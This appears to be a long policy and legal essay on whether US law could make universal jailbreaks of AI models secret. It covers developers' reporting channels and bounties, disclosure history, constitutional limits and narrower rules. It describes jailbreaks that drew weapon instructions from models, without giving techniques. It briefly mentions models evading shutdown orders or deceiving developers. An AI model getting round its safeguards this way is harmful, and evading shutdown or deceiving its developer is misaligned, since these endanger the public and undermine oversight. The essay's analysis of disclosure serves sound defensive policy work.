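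People could still look for jailbreaks, but the rule would limit what they could do after finding one, including telling a teammate or a supervisor. Contest organisers would face the same limit. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a competition with $300,000 in prizes for ways of jailbreaking leading companies' models. Its judges would need authorisation to read the winning entries.

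The finder then has to work out where to send the report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, and drew on consultations with 49 experts. Many researchers didn't know that the developers' reporting routes existed. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and the forms had between seven and 53 fields. Sending a report to the wrong place now wastes some of the researcher's time, but under a secrecy law it might be a crime.

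People who report flaws in AI models already face a similar problem with child sexual abuse material. If a model produces it, they may break the law merely by keeping or submitting the evidence. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems explain what to do. A jailbreak rule modelled on the Atomic Energy Act would be milder, because possession alone would be legal. But people nervous about the law might still leave out details the developer needs to reproduce the flaw.

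After receiving a report, the developer decides how serious the jailbreak is. The developer may want a virologist to judge whether the model's answer would work, and the finder may want another expert to challenge a low rating. Under restriction, both would need permission to show anyone the material, so the developer's rating would be hard to dispute.

Engineers next reproduce the jailbreak, write variations on it and train classifiers to recognise them. This work would copy the restricted text into training sets, automated tests and logs. If the law copied the system for nuclear secrets, everyone with access would need a clearance, which can take months and is generally open only to US citizens, so foreign engineers would have to stop working on the fix. Congress could avoid most of this delay by authorising whole companies, but then thousands of employees could have access to the secret.

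The same jailbreak may work on other companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that a person who spots a flaw in one system usually doesn't check whether others have it. A secrecy law would need a list of companies allowed to receive the warning. The list would probably include OpenAI, but might leave out a Chinese developer and the many small firms that build products on other companies' models. Officials might not want to help a Chinese competitor, but criminals can use its unfixed model against Americans.

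Anthropic had to loosen the confidentiality terms on software flaws in its agreements with the Project Glasswing partners, who had asked for those terms. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that the company later let the partners share what they found, so they could warn other companies, regulators and the people who maintain the affected software.

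### Reporting channels in 2026

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

| Developer | Where a jailbreak report can go | Terms or response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A private bounty programme for biological jailbreaks | Application and non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, weapons | A bounty programme | Application and non-disclosure agreement |
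| Anthropic, hacking | An open channel for Fable 5 | No non-disclosure agreement and no payment |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form; its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | No promise of action |
| Meta | Its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | None |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address; its bounty programme excludes jailbreaks | Automated reply to a report in October 2025 |

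Barton-Cooper himself sent that October report, which described a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI may have fixed the flaw without telling him, but a finder who hears nothing can't know whether to keep waiting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies ignore reports because a written record could help someone sue them. Legal scholars have warned about this incentive, though nobody has shown that it explains SpaceXAI's silence.

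These companies are typical of the industry. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. Jailbreaks came up 11 times, and only three companies accepted them as flaws to report.

Google gave two reasons for excluding jailbreaks. The first was that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That reasoning suits ordinary computer security, where the usual worry is that an attacker will reach other people's data, but it is much weaker when the user wants help with a weapon, because the victims are outside the session. The second was that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Google is probably right, but a company can still block the most dangerous ones.

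Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that researchers outside the bounty programmes have no safe way to report a weapons-related jailbreak directly to developers. That overstates the problem at Anthropic, which has offered a form on its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page for universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. Under its general bug bounty policy as of May 2026, the company did not reward jailbreaks but asked people to report them by email. Still, these routes are not working well if two specialists overlooked them.

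In July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its biological bounty would run continuously, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. By November, the company's bug bounty programme was offering up to $172,000 with bonuses for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026). But the biological programme's confidentiality terms put off some of the people it needs. One Hacker News user quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave was interested in the work but thought a non-disclosure agreement was "a lot to ask".

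Even an open reporting channel doesn't guarantee an answer. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, reported a researcher's complaint that Anthropic was not answering emails about a jailbreak that still worked. The researcher had described several such jailbreaks in July with colleagues from the Software Engineering Institute. This is only the researcher's account, but it suggests that involving an experienced coordinator may not be enough to get a jailbreak fixed.

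### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose reform in two stages. In the first, which could start at once, developers would narrow their non-disclosure agreements, publish the standards they use to rate jailbreaks, accept reports all year and share data with one another. The narrower agreements would let people who find jailbreaks warn governments and other affected developers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an information-sharing agreement, but the public cannot see how much they use it.

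In the second stage, an independent organisation would receive reports, check who sent them and have specialists rate the jailbreaks. It would tell every affected developer at the same time and set a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish and would pay them a reward from a fund financed by the developers. It would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long repairs took.

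The model for this is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). When someone reports a software flaw, its staff review the report, contact the affected companies and arrange a date for disclosure. They can give the flaw a public identification number and publish a note telling users what to do, so a company cannot suppress the finding forever by refusing to answer.

FLARE-AI is an early attempt to connect AI researchers to this system. A finder fills in one form with six required fields, and the software turns the answers into a machine-readable report. It suggests which developers, databases and security bodies should get the report, and the finder chooses among them. CERT/CC is one possible recipient.

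In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. They released their reporting system, FLARE-AI, as a demonstration in July, when it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet shown that it leads to faster repairs.

A supporter of secrecy could accept nearly all of this. Congress could authorise CERT/CC to receive restricted jailbreaks and pass them to developers, which would solve much of the problem of notifying other companies. A central store of unrepaired jailbreaks would be a tempting target for hackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by not keeping reports, but an organisation that managed embargoes would have to keep them. The remaining conflict is that CERT/CC's embargoes end in publication, while a born-secret jailbreak stays secret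 until an official releases it.

### The dispute over full disclosure

Software companies and researchers argued for years about when to publish flaws. CERT/CC began in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled much of the early internet. At first it generally kept a flaw secret until the software's maker had a fix. Critics complained that some companies then did nothing for months or years. In 1993 some of these critics started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people published flaws in full, often with code showing how to exploit them. This practice became known as full disclosure.

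CERT/CC moved towards the critics in 2000, when it announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, even if the company had no repair. A year later Scott Culp, a Microsoft security manager, attacked full disclosure in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), arguing that publishing working attack code had helped people write destructive worms such as Code Red. Ready-made code does save attackers a lot of work, but Microsoft had released a repair for the flaw that Code Red used about a month before the worm spread, and many customers had not installed it.

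Most of the industry eventually settled on coordinated disclosure with a deadline, after which researchers can publish even if the company hasn't fixed the flaw. Google's research team Project Zero usually gives other companies 90 days. Anthropic also has a coordinated disclosure policy for flaws Claude finds in other people's software. Both companies therefore accept this principle for software, but Google doesn't apply it to jailbreaks and Anthropic applies it only to some of them.

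Reformers in AI mostly want the same compromise. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed extending it from security holes to other kinds of AI failure. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents a plan by 34 authors to protect good-faith researchers and give developers a chance to fix flaws before publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a powerful jailbreak is not safe to post on social media before the developer has fixed it. Reformers therefore disagree with supporters of automatic secrecy mainly about what should happen after the fix, or when a developer refuses to make one.

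### What researchers and the public learn from publication

Published findings let outsiders check what developers claim about their products. A company that advertises its safeguards has little reason to publicise a failure, and a researcher who has signed a non-disclosure agreement cannot publicly correct the company's claims. Publication also helps customers choose between models. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reported a roughly hundredfold difference between the strongest and weakest safeguards.

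Neither use requires publishing a jailbreak string. FAR.AI can report that it broke a model, how long this took and what it cost. A law that restricted only strings would leave most of this information legal to publish, but a law covering "all data concerning" jailbreaks might not. Readers who never see the string have to trust the tester, so at least one other qualified group should be able to check the result by repeating the test. Under automatic secrecy, the government would decide which groups could repeat it.

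Researchers who build defences need more detail. They have to know what kind of weakness an attack exploits, and they need examples to test a repair. Large developers can find many examples themselves or get them through the Frontier Model Forum. Universities, small companies and people who maintain open-weight models depend more on published work.

But much of that work may not teach them anything. *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay from 2025, argues that academic research on jailbreaks has become a contest for slightly higher success rates, with many papers making a small change to a known attack and reporting that it works a few percent more often. It urges researchers to ask whether they have found a new weakness or only a better way to exploit an old one. It compares jailbreaks with buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. After the first description of that flaw,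 the important papers introduced fundamentally new kinds of attack or new defences, and the field did not need hundreds of minor variations.

The essay is persuasive about academic value, but it gives little support to a secrecy law. A paper that slightly improves a familiar attack teaches defenders little and usually gives attackers little, so suppressing it would do almost no good. A paper that reveals a new kind of weakness could be very useful to both sides, so the law would have the greatest effect on the research defenders need most. The essay notes that researchers still test models with one important early attack and largely ignore its slightly improved successors. They would have lost that standard test if the law had made the attack secret from the moment it was found.

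### Whether openness speeds repair

The best evidence comes from software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studied flaws recorded by CERT/CC and a commercial database, and found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. The record of Google's Project Zero also suggests that disclosure encourages repairs. Between 2019 and 2021 it reported 376 flaws under its 90-day disclosure deadline, and companies fixed 351 of them. But that figure has no comparison group, and companies may take a report from Google more seriously than one from a stranger.

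Publication also attracts attackers. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) examined records from about 11 million computers to find attacks on undisclosed flaws. After disclosure, attacks on those flaws rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Together these studies explain why deadlines became popular. A company that knows publication is coming has a reason to hurry, and if it finishes in time, the repair is ready before attackers learn about the flaw.

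There seems to be no comparable study of jailbreaks, and the individual cases are hard to interpret. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier group of researchers who reported a flaw to the makers of several commercial language systems. The group got little response, and most of the makers had not fixed the flaw by the time the group published its results. Anthropic fixed the reported Fable 5 technique within 18 days, but the government had forced the model offline, which put much more pressure on the company than a blog post would. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this pressure also explains why Anthropic opened its channel for hacking jailbreaks but kept strict terms for weapons.

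Private reports can also get jailbreaks fixed. In a 2025 report on its safeguards against biological and similar misuse, Anthropic wrote that bounty hunters and other testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had effective remedies for all of them. The company was assessing itself, but the claim is plausible because it was paying people to find these flaws and wanted to release its models. Publication probably adds little when a developer is already motivated to fix jailbreaks. It matters much more when a company excludes them from its programme or doesn't answer emails reporting them.

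Publication may put less pressure on AI developers than on software companies to fix flaws. A software flaw usually endangers the company's own customers, who will demand a repair, whereas a jailbreak mainly endangers other people. An AI developer's customers may dislike the repair if it makes the model refuse more harmless requests, as happened with Fable 5. Developers still want to avoid damage to their reputations and action by regulators, but a jailbreak that few people hear about may not lead to either.

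In another way, disclosure after a repair is safer for hosted models than for software. When a company publishes a software repair, attackers can study it and attack customers who haven't installed it, as happened with Code Red. When a company repairs a hosted model, no customer is left using the unrepaired version. If the repair blocks only a particular string and the technique behind it still works, a finder could publish the general result and withhold the technique for longer.

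The earlier rediscovery example can also show how much the speed of repair matters. **This is an illustration, and the repair times are assumptions.** Suppose again that attackers independently find a particular jailbreak at a rate of 0.10 a month. If the repair takes *t* months and nobody publishes, the average time for which at least one attacker has a working jailbreak is:

*t − (1 − exp(−0.10t)) / 0.10*

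| What the finder and developer do | Time until repair | Average time attackers have the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| The finder publishes at once and the developer hurries | Half a month | 0.5 months |
| The finder reports privately and the developer acts promptly | One month | 0.05 months |
| Secrecy rules slow the repair | Four months | 0.7 months |
| The finder stays silent and the developer ignores the report | 24 months | 14.9 months |

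In this example, secrecy with a slow repair gives attackers slightly more time than immediate publication does. Publication could still cause more harm, because many more attackers would learn of the jailbreak. A private report followed by a prompt repair is far better than either, but it works only if the developer acts, so a finder whose report goes unanswered needs some way to force a response.

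A born-secret rule would remove the usual pressure on developers to fix jailbreaks, which is the threat to publish. Congress could replace it with a legal duty to repair serious jailbreaks by a deadline, and officials could enforce that duty without revealing the flaw. They would need enough staff to check each repair and enough independence to penalise a company that failed to comply. Without such a duty, the rule would silence the finder and let a developer keep ignoring the report.

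## Would the US Constitution and existing statutes allow it?

Under existing law, US officials can classify a jailbreak that the government finds or pays someone to find, but they have little power over one that a private person finds independently. Congress would have to pass a new statute to make all universal jailbreaks secret from the moment they are found, and courts would review that statute under the First Amendment.

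### What officials can classify now

Outside the nuclear field, presidents set most of the rules on government secrets. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, from September 2026, notes that executive orders still govern almost all classification. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets an official classify information only if four conditions hold:

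1. The official has the authority to classify.
2. The US government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone else produce it.
3. The information falls into a listed category.
4. The official finds that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

A serious jailbreak could meet the third condition, since the categories include scientific matters and system vulnerabilities that relate to national security. The second condition excludes most private findings, such as a jailbreak that a hobbyist discovers at home, because they are not produced for the government.

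President Carter's 1978 order was more explicit about private research. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, it barred officials from classifying the product of such research until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it, unless the work drew on classified information the researcher had been given. Obama's order has no such sentence, but its second condition has much the same effect. Obama's order also forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

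Some jailbreaks fall within Obama's classification order. A White House order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified process for assessing models' advanced hacking abilities. If government testers found a universal jailbreak during that work, officials could classify it. They could also classify one that the UK AI Security Institute shared in confidence, and Obama's order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of such foreign information causes damage.

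A jailbreak that a private researcher reports to a federal agency is a harder case. Officials might argue that they now control the information and classify the agency's copy on that basis. But the researcher would still have the original, and the order's penalties apply only to the government's employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees.

For those groups, the order comes close to secrecy from creation. An employee or contractor who produces information and believes it needs classifying must protect it at once and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Unlike the rules for Restricted Data, the order also requires an end date or event for each secret, and it forbids indefinite classification. An official could therefore classify a jailbreak until the developer repairs it.

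### Existing statutes and new bills

Few existing statutes would keep a privately discovered jailbreak secret. The Espionage Act protects information about the national defence, but courts have generally required that the government keep that information closely held, which it can't do with a finding it has never seen. A 1999 law makes it a crime to distribute instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction, but only if the person intends someone to use them in a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans to. That law applies more readily to a model's harmful output than to the jailbreak that produced it. Export rules exempt published information, so they are a poor basis for stopping publication.

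Recent AI laws mostly regulate developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covers a June bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. Another House bill, described by the Office of Rep. Lieu, would let the Homeland Security secretary decide when an AI emergency requires intervention. Its triggers include a model trying to evade a shutdown order and incidents that kill at least 10 people.

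Three broader bills were before Congress in early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. As described there, the bills place duties on the companies that build AI, and none makes an outsider's jailbreak secret. One, the SAFE AI Act, could still lead to more classified jailbreaks, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and officials could classify what the evaluators found.

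### Speech or an instruction to a machine

Suppose Congress made every universal jailbreak of a leading model secret from the moment it was created. Disclosing one to anyone except the developer or a designated agency would be a crime if the person had "reason to believe" that someone would use it to injure the United States, as under the nuclear law. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a disclosure, and the secrecy would last until an official lifted it.

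The government might first argue that a jailbreak string is a tool for operating a machine, so restricting it barely restricts speech. Its best precedent is *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 case about DeCSS, a program that got past the copy protection on DVDs. The hacker magazine *2600* had posted the program on its website, and film studios sued under a law against distributing such tools. The federal appeals court in New York accepted that code is speech. But it held that the law targeted what the program did when run, so it applied a fairly lenient test and upheld an order against posting the program or knowingly linking to copies.

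The most relevant similarity between a jailbreak string and DeCSS is that both defeat a safeguard as soon as someone uses them. But many jailbreak strings are ordinary prose, and a person can learn something about how a model works by reading one. The order against *2600* also left people free to explain the weaknesses of DVD protection. A rule covering "all data concerning" jailbreaks would not allow the equivalent explanation, which a court would have trouble treating as a machine part.

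The Supreme Court was sceptical of a similar argument in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The government said that a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups regulated conduct. The Court replied that, for these plaintiffs, whether the ban applied depended on what they wanted to say, and it used a more demanding test. The government still won, because the justices deferred to its judgement about terrorism. They also stressed that the law left people free to speak independently of the groups, whereas a born-secret rule would restrict people even if they were working with nobody else.

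A law restricting only the jailbreak string might therefore get the lenient test from *Corley*. A law that also restricted techniques and explanations would probably face strict scrutiny, the test courts usually apply to laws that single out speech for its content. The government would have to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would achieve the same goal. Preventing a biological attack is clearly a compelling interest, but the government would have more difficulty explaining why an embargo until the jailbreak is fixed would not be enough.

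### Prior restraint or punishment afterwards

The constitutional test also depends on whether the statute is a prior restraint. Oakes, a federal appeals judge, defined the term in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint Since the Pentagon Papers* (1982) as an official restriction on a communication before its publication, whether it comes from a legislature, an executive or a court. A born-secret statute fits that definition. But in *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court used the term for court and administrative orders that forbid speech in advance, and distinguished them from criminal penalties after the fact.

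Someone who publishes in violation of a criminal law can usually argue at trial that the law is unconstitutional, but someone who disobeys a court order not to publish usually cannot use that defense, so they must stay silent while they appeal. Oakes quoted the legal scholar Alexander Bickel, "A criminal statute chills, prior restraint freezes," and added that the threat of punishment can also make people censor themselves.

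The hypothetical statute's criminal penalties would apply after a disclosure, while any injunction would be a prior restraint. Automatic secrecy is harder to classify because no official has forbidden a particular publication. Still, the finder can speak freely only after an official lifts the secrecy, so the rule works much like a licensing system. Oakes traced American hostility to prior restraint to English laws that required a licence to publish, so a court that looked at how the rule worked would have good reason to treat it as a prior restraint.

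### Whether the harm is direct and immediate

To get an injunction, the government would have to show a danger like the one Judge Warren found in *The Progressive*'s article. Its case would be stronger in one respect, because an attacker could use a jailbreak string the day it was published. But the harm would still depend on someone else choosing to attack and being able to carry it out, which weakens the claim that publication would directly cause the harm.

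Timing helped decide the Pentagon Papers case. Oakes recalled having doubts about one cable and some material on Thailand. But the documents covered nothing after 1968, and he thought the government had not shown with reasonable certainty that publishing them would gravely and immediately endanger the conduct of the war. He also thought officials' indiscriminate overclassification cast doubt on how vital the documents were. A jailbreak can go out of date much faster, so the government's evidence might be strong at first but worthless within days if the flaw is repaired.

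The government could best argue that Congress can study the danger and pass a specific law, as Justice White suggested in 1971, and that courts often defer to such judgements on national security. It could add that few people have a lawful use for an unrepaired string, and that the finder could still send it to the developer. The law professor Eugene Volokh proposed in 2005 that courts should generally protect speech that helps criminals, but with exceptions that might apply here. He would allow restrictions on speech that has almost no lawful value or that could cause extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear attack or a plague.

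Opponents would answer that the government has to prove extraordinary harm from particular information before it can rely on such an exception. Warren read Morland's draft and sworn statements from experts before he issued an injunction. A born-secret statute would restrict strings that nobody had yet written, because Congress predicted that each would be dangerous enough. This is the strongest constitutional objection to automatic secrecy, because the danger varies so much from one jailbreak to another. A court might well block publication of one unpatched jailbreak after seeing evidence that it gave novices serious help with a biological weapon, but it would be much less likely to uphold the same restriction on the whole category.

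In a 1982 lecture that examined *The Progressive*, among others, Oakes warned that several recent cases foreshadowed a dangerous expansion of the exceptions to the rule against prior restraint. No higher court has since ruled on whether Congress can make a private citizen's own ideas secret from the moment they arise, so the nuclear rule is uncertain authority for a similar rule on jailbreaks.

### Vague terms and the person's state of mind

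A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials no real standard for enforcing it. Courts apply this test more strictly when the law affects speech. Warren rejected this objection to the Atomic Energy Act only "as applied to this case", where officials had already told the editors which passages were restricted. Someone who gets a surprising answer from a chatbot would have no such warning.

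Congress could reduce the problem, though not remove it, by naming the models, subjects and tests that count. A challenger could separately object that the law covers too much lawful speech, but would have to show that the amount is substantial compared with what the law can properly restrict. A ban on "all data concerning" jailbreaks would probably fail because it would cover ordinary safety research, while a ban on jailbreak strings for biological weapons might survive.

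Requiring prosecutors to prove a defendant's state of mind can make a vague law more acceptable. When the Supreme Court upheld part of the Espionage Act in 1941, it relied on the requirement that a defendant act with intent or "reason to believe" that the information would harm the United States or help a foreign country. In the Court's view, this limited the law to people who had acted in bad faith.

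The condition would exclude fewer people under a jailbreak law. Anyone who publishes a working universal jailbreak has some reason to believe that a criminal will try it, even if the purpose is to make a negligent company repair its model. If judges read "reason to believe" as what a sensible person would have known, the law would come close to punishing carelessness. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish threats under that standard and had to prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker knew others might take the words as threats and ignored that risk. The Court worried that a lower standard would deter people from lawful speech.

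Any secrecy law would risk being struck down if it had no mental element, such as a requirement that the person knew the text was a jailbreak. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court overturned a bookseller's conviction under a law that punished people for stocking an obscene book even if they did not know what was in it. A novelist would be in a similar position if a line in their book later turned out to be a jailbreak.

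A safer statute would require proof that the person knew the jailbreak worked across many dangerous tasks and knew the developer had not fixed it. Requiring intent to help a crime, as the 1999 law on weapons instructions often does, would be safer still. But that requirement would exempt careless or defiant researchers who post dangerous jailbreaks publicly, and they are among the people the law's supporters most want to stop.

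### How soon a court must decide

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) sets out what a government must do if it requires people to get permission before they speak. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that the censors would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the state's procedure did too little to protect lawful films.

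The Court required three safeguards. The censor must go to court and prove that the law can restrict the film. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the existing situation. The court must reach a final decision promptly. In 1971 the Court applied similar limits to customs officers who seized allegedly obscene imports, giving the government 14 days to start a case and the trial court 60 days to finish it.

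The government could argue that rules for film censors should not govern national security. But in *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), the appeals court in New York used *Freedman* when it reviewed a ban on companies disclosing FBI demands for customer records. The court held that if a company objected to the ban, the government had 30 days to ask a judge to approve it, and the case should end within another 60.

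Automatic secrecy conflicts with this procedure from the start because no official has made a decision that a judge could review. The burden falls on the finder, who may be afraid even to show the jailbreak to a lawyer. Congress could let finders give notice that they intend to publish, with the restriction ending unless the government sued within a fixed time. It would also have to let them discuss the jailbreak with a lawyer and an expert witness. The jailbreak would still be secret from creation, but only briefly unless officials justified keeping it secret.

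Courts can rule quickly when they have to. In the Pentagon Papers case, Oakes's court had about 72 hours to consider a record of 7,000 pages, while the government said it needed 45 days just to declassify the documents. The Supreme Court ruled 15 days after the government first sued. But the injunction against *The Progressive* lasted about six months without an appeals ruling.

A developer might fix a jailbreak before even a fast court could rule on it. Anthropic blocked the reported Fable 5 technique within 18 days, so a 60-day trial about such a jailbreak could end long after the string had stopped working. The delay would do the finder little harm if the restriction ended with the repair, but otherwise the finder would be waiting for permission to discuss a string that no longer worked on the model.

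### An employee, an independent researcher and a journalist

A developer's employees would have the weakest constitutional claim. They usually sign confidentiality agreements, which a company can enforce without a secrecy statute. The government has even broader power over people who worked for it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book because he had broken a promise to submit it for review, even though the government did not claim the book contained classified information.

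That decision would not automatically justify prosecuting an AI company's engineer, who made no promise to the government. The new statute would turn a breach of contract into a crime, and an employer could no longer give permission to publish. The statute could also discourage an engineer from warning outsiders that the company was ignoring a dangerous flaw. Congress would need to protect disclosures to regulators and to lawyers advising these employees.

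An independent researcher has made no promise, except perhaps to follow the chatbot's terms of use. A researcher who breaks those terms may lose an account, but the breach gives the government no general right to control what the researcher has learned. The researcher's claim would be strongest for a general explanation of why a safeguard fails and weakest for a string that still works and gets expert help with a weapon from the model. Posting the string publicly would be harder to defend than showing it to another specialist, though the automatic rule would forbid both.

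A journalist who receives the string from a source would rely on *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). Someone had illegally recorded a telephone call between two teachers' union officials, and a radio host broadcast the recording. The Supreme Court protected him because he had no part in the recording and the call concerned a public issue. The courts also let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, even though the government said they were stolen.

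A widely used model's failure is also a public issue, so a journalist would have a strong right to report that the jailbreak exists, what it unlocked and whether the company responded. The right to print the string is much less certain. Two justices whose votes were necessary for the majority in *Bartnicki* wrote separately to keep the ruling narrow, and readers can judge a company's conduct without seeing the string. But the journalist might need to show it to an expert to confirm the story. The hypothetical statute would treat that as a disclosure too, even if the article left the string out.

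### A researcher abroad

US courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. If Congress said nothing about conduct abroad, a researcher in Lahore who published a jailbreak on a Pakistani website would probably be beyond the law's reach. That would probably be true even if the researcher had tested the jailbreak on servers in the United States, because the crime would be the disclosure, which happened in Pakistan.

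Congress could write the law to cover people abroad. The First Amendment would probably not protect a foreign researcher there, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. An American researcher abroad would keep those rights, but Congress has more power to regulate US citizens overseas than foreigners. In either case, prosecutors would have to get the researcher into an American court. Most extradition treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and few other governments are likely to make it a crime for their own researchers to disclose a jailbreak of an American company's model.

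Once the string was on a foreign website, Americans could read it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the law burdened their right to receive it. A born-secret rule need not punish reading, but it could punish an American security engineer for forwarding the string to a colleague. The government's case for punishing the engineer would be weak if attackers could find the original with a search engine and the engineer needed the string to protect a company from them, though the government could argue that each additional copy still helps attackers.

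## Rules narrower than automatic secrecy

A judge reviewing a born-secret law for jailbreaks would ask whether a less restrictive rule could achieve the same goal. Congress has at least four options. It could have officials classify jailbreaks one at a time, require developers to report them to the government, require finders to stay silent for a fixed period, or let finders publish only if they leave out the details that make the jailbreak work. In December 2026, the US government and two AI companies combined several of these rules to handle newly discovered weaknesses in encryption.

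### Classifying one finding at a time

Officials can already classify a jailbreak that the government owns, controls or produced. To cover private findings, Congress could let a senior official send the finder a written secrecy order, roughly as the Patent Office does with inventions. A well-drafted law would require the official to identify the jailbreak string and the affected models, describe the expected damage and set an end date for the order.

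The finder would then know exactly what was secret and would have a decision to challenge in court. The Energy Department adopted a similar approach for privately generated nuclear information in 1998, although it had long regarded such information as secret from the moment it was created.

Officials can't classify a jailbreak they haven't heard of, and someone may post it first. Once they hear of one, they can act fast. The June export order came about a day after Amazon's chief executive told officials about the Fable 5 jailbreak. But such a quick decision leaves little time to compare the jailbroken model with others already on the market. Anthropic later made that comparison and showed that this jailbreak added little to what those models could already do. A law could allow a hold of a few days while experts made the comparison, and the hold would end unless an official then signed a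 full order.

To avoid slowing the repair, the order would have to list the developer's engineers as permitted recipients, including the foreign ones.

### Telling the government

A law could require people to notify the government of a universal jailbreak without stopping them from speaking about it. Officials could then warn other developers and likely targets, or classify the finding if it is dangerous enough. The White House order of June 2, 2026, set up two channels that might carry such notices, but both are voluntary and the order never mentions jailbreaks.

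Section 2(d) told the Treasury Secretary to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA and other agencies. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute patches. It would cover jailbreaks only if officials read "software vulnerabilities" broadly. Under section 3, developers can give the government access to powerful models, under nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Government testers might find jailbreaks in that time.

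By its own terms, section 3 also cannot be used to authorize compulsory licensing of new models. That limit applies only to section 3, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from requiring a licence for Fable 5 under export law ten days later.

When the export controls ended on June 30, Anthropic promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks. It also promised to share the safeguards it built in response, so that the government could test them independently, and to take part in the section 2(d) clearinghouse. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banks, it would begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity. Officials have some power to hold Anthropic to these promises, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick warned that he could restore the licence requirement. But Anthropic decides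 which jailbreaks are significant, it set no deadline in hours or days, and its promises don't bind its competitors. The company wants regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

Existing AI rules cover little of this. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. That term covers injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It does not cover a jailbreak that a tester finds before anyone gets hurt.

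The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Developers that sign it promise safeguards that can withstand jailbreaking. They must also update the risk report they give the EU's AI Office if they have reasonable grounds to think the report's safety case no longer holds. A severe universal jailbreak could well meet that test, but the developer is the first to judge whether it does. Neither the California law nor the code places any duty on outsiders who find a jailbreak.

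Congress could require developers to report any jailbreak above a set severity within, say, 72 hours. Putting the same duty on hobbyists would be harder to defend, because they would again have to judge severity on their own, and some would probably stop looking for jailbreaks.

An agency that learns of a flaw may also prefer to exploit it. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws leans towards secrecy, and that it probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. A spy agency might similarly want to keep using a jailbreak of a foreign company's model. A notice law should therefore require the agency that receives each report to pass it to the affected developer.

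### A fixed embargo

An embargo frees the finder to speak if officials do nothing, so the government has to justify any further silence.

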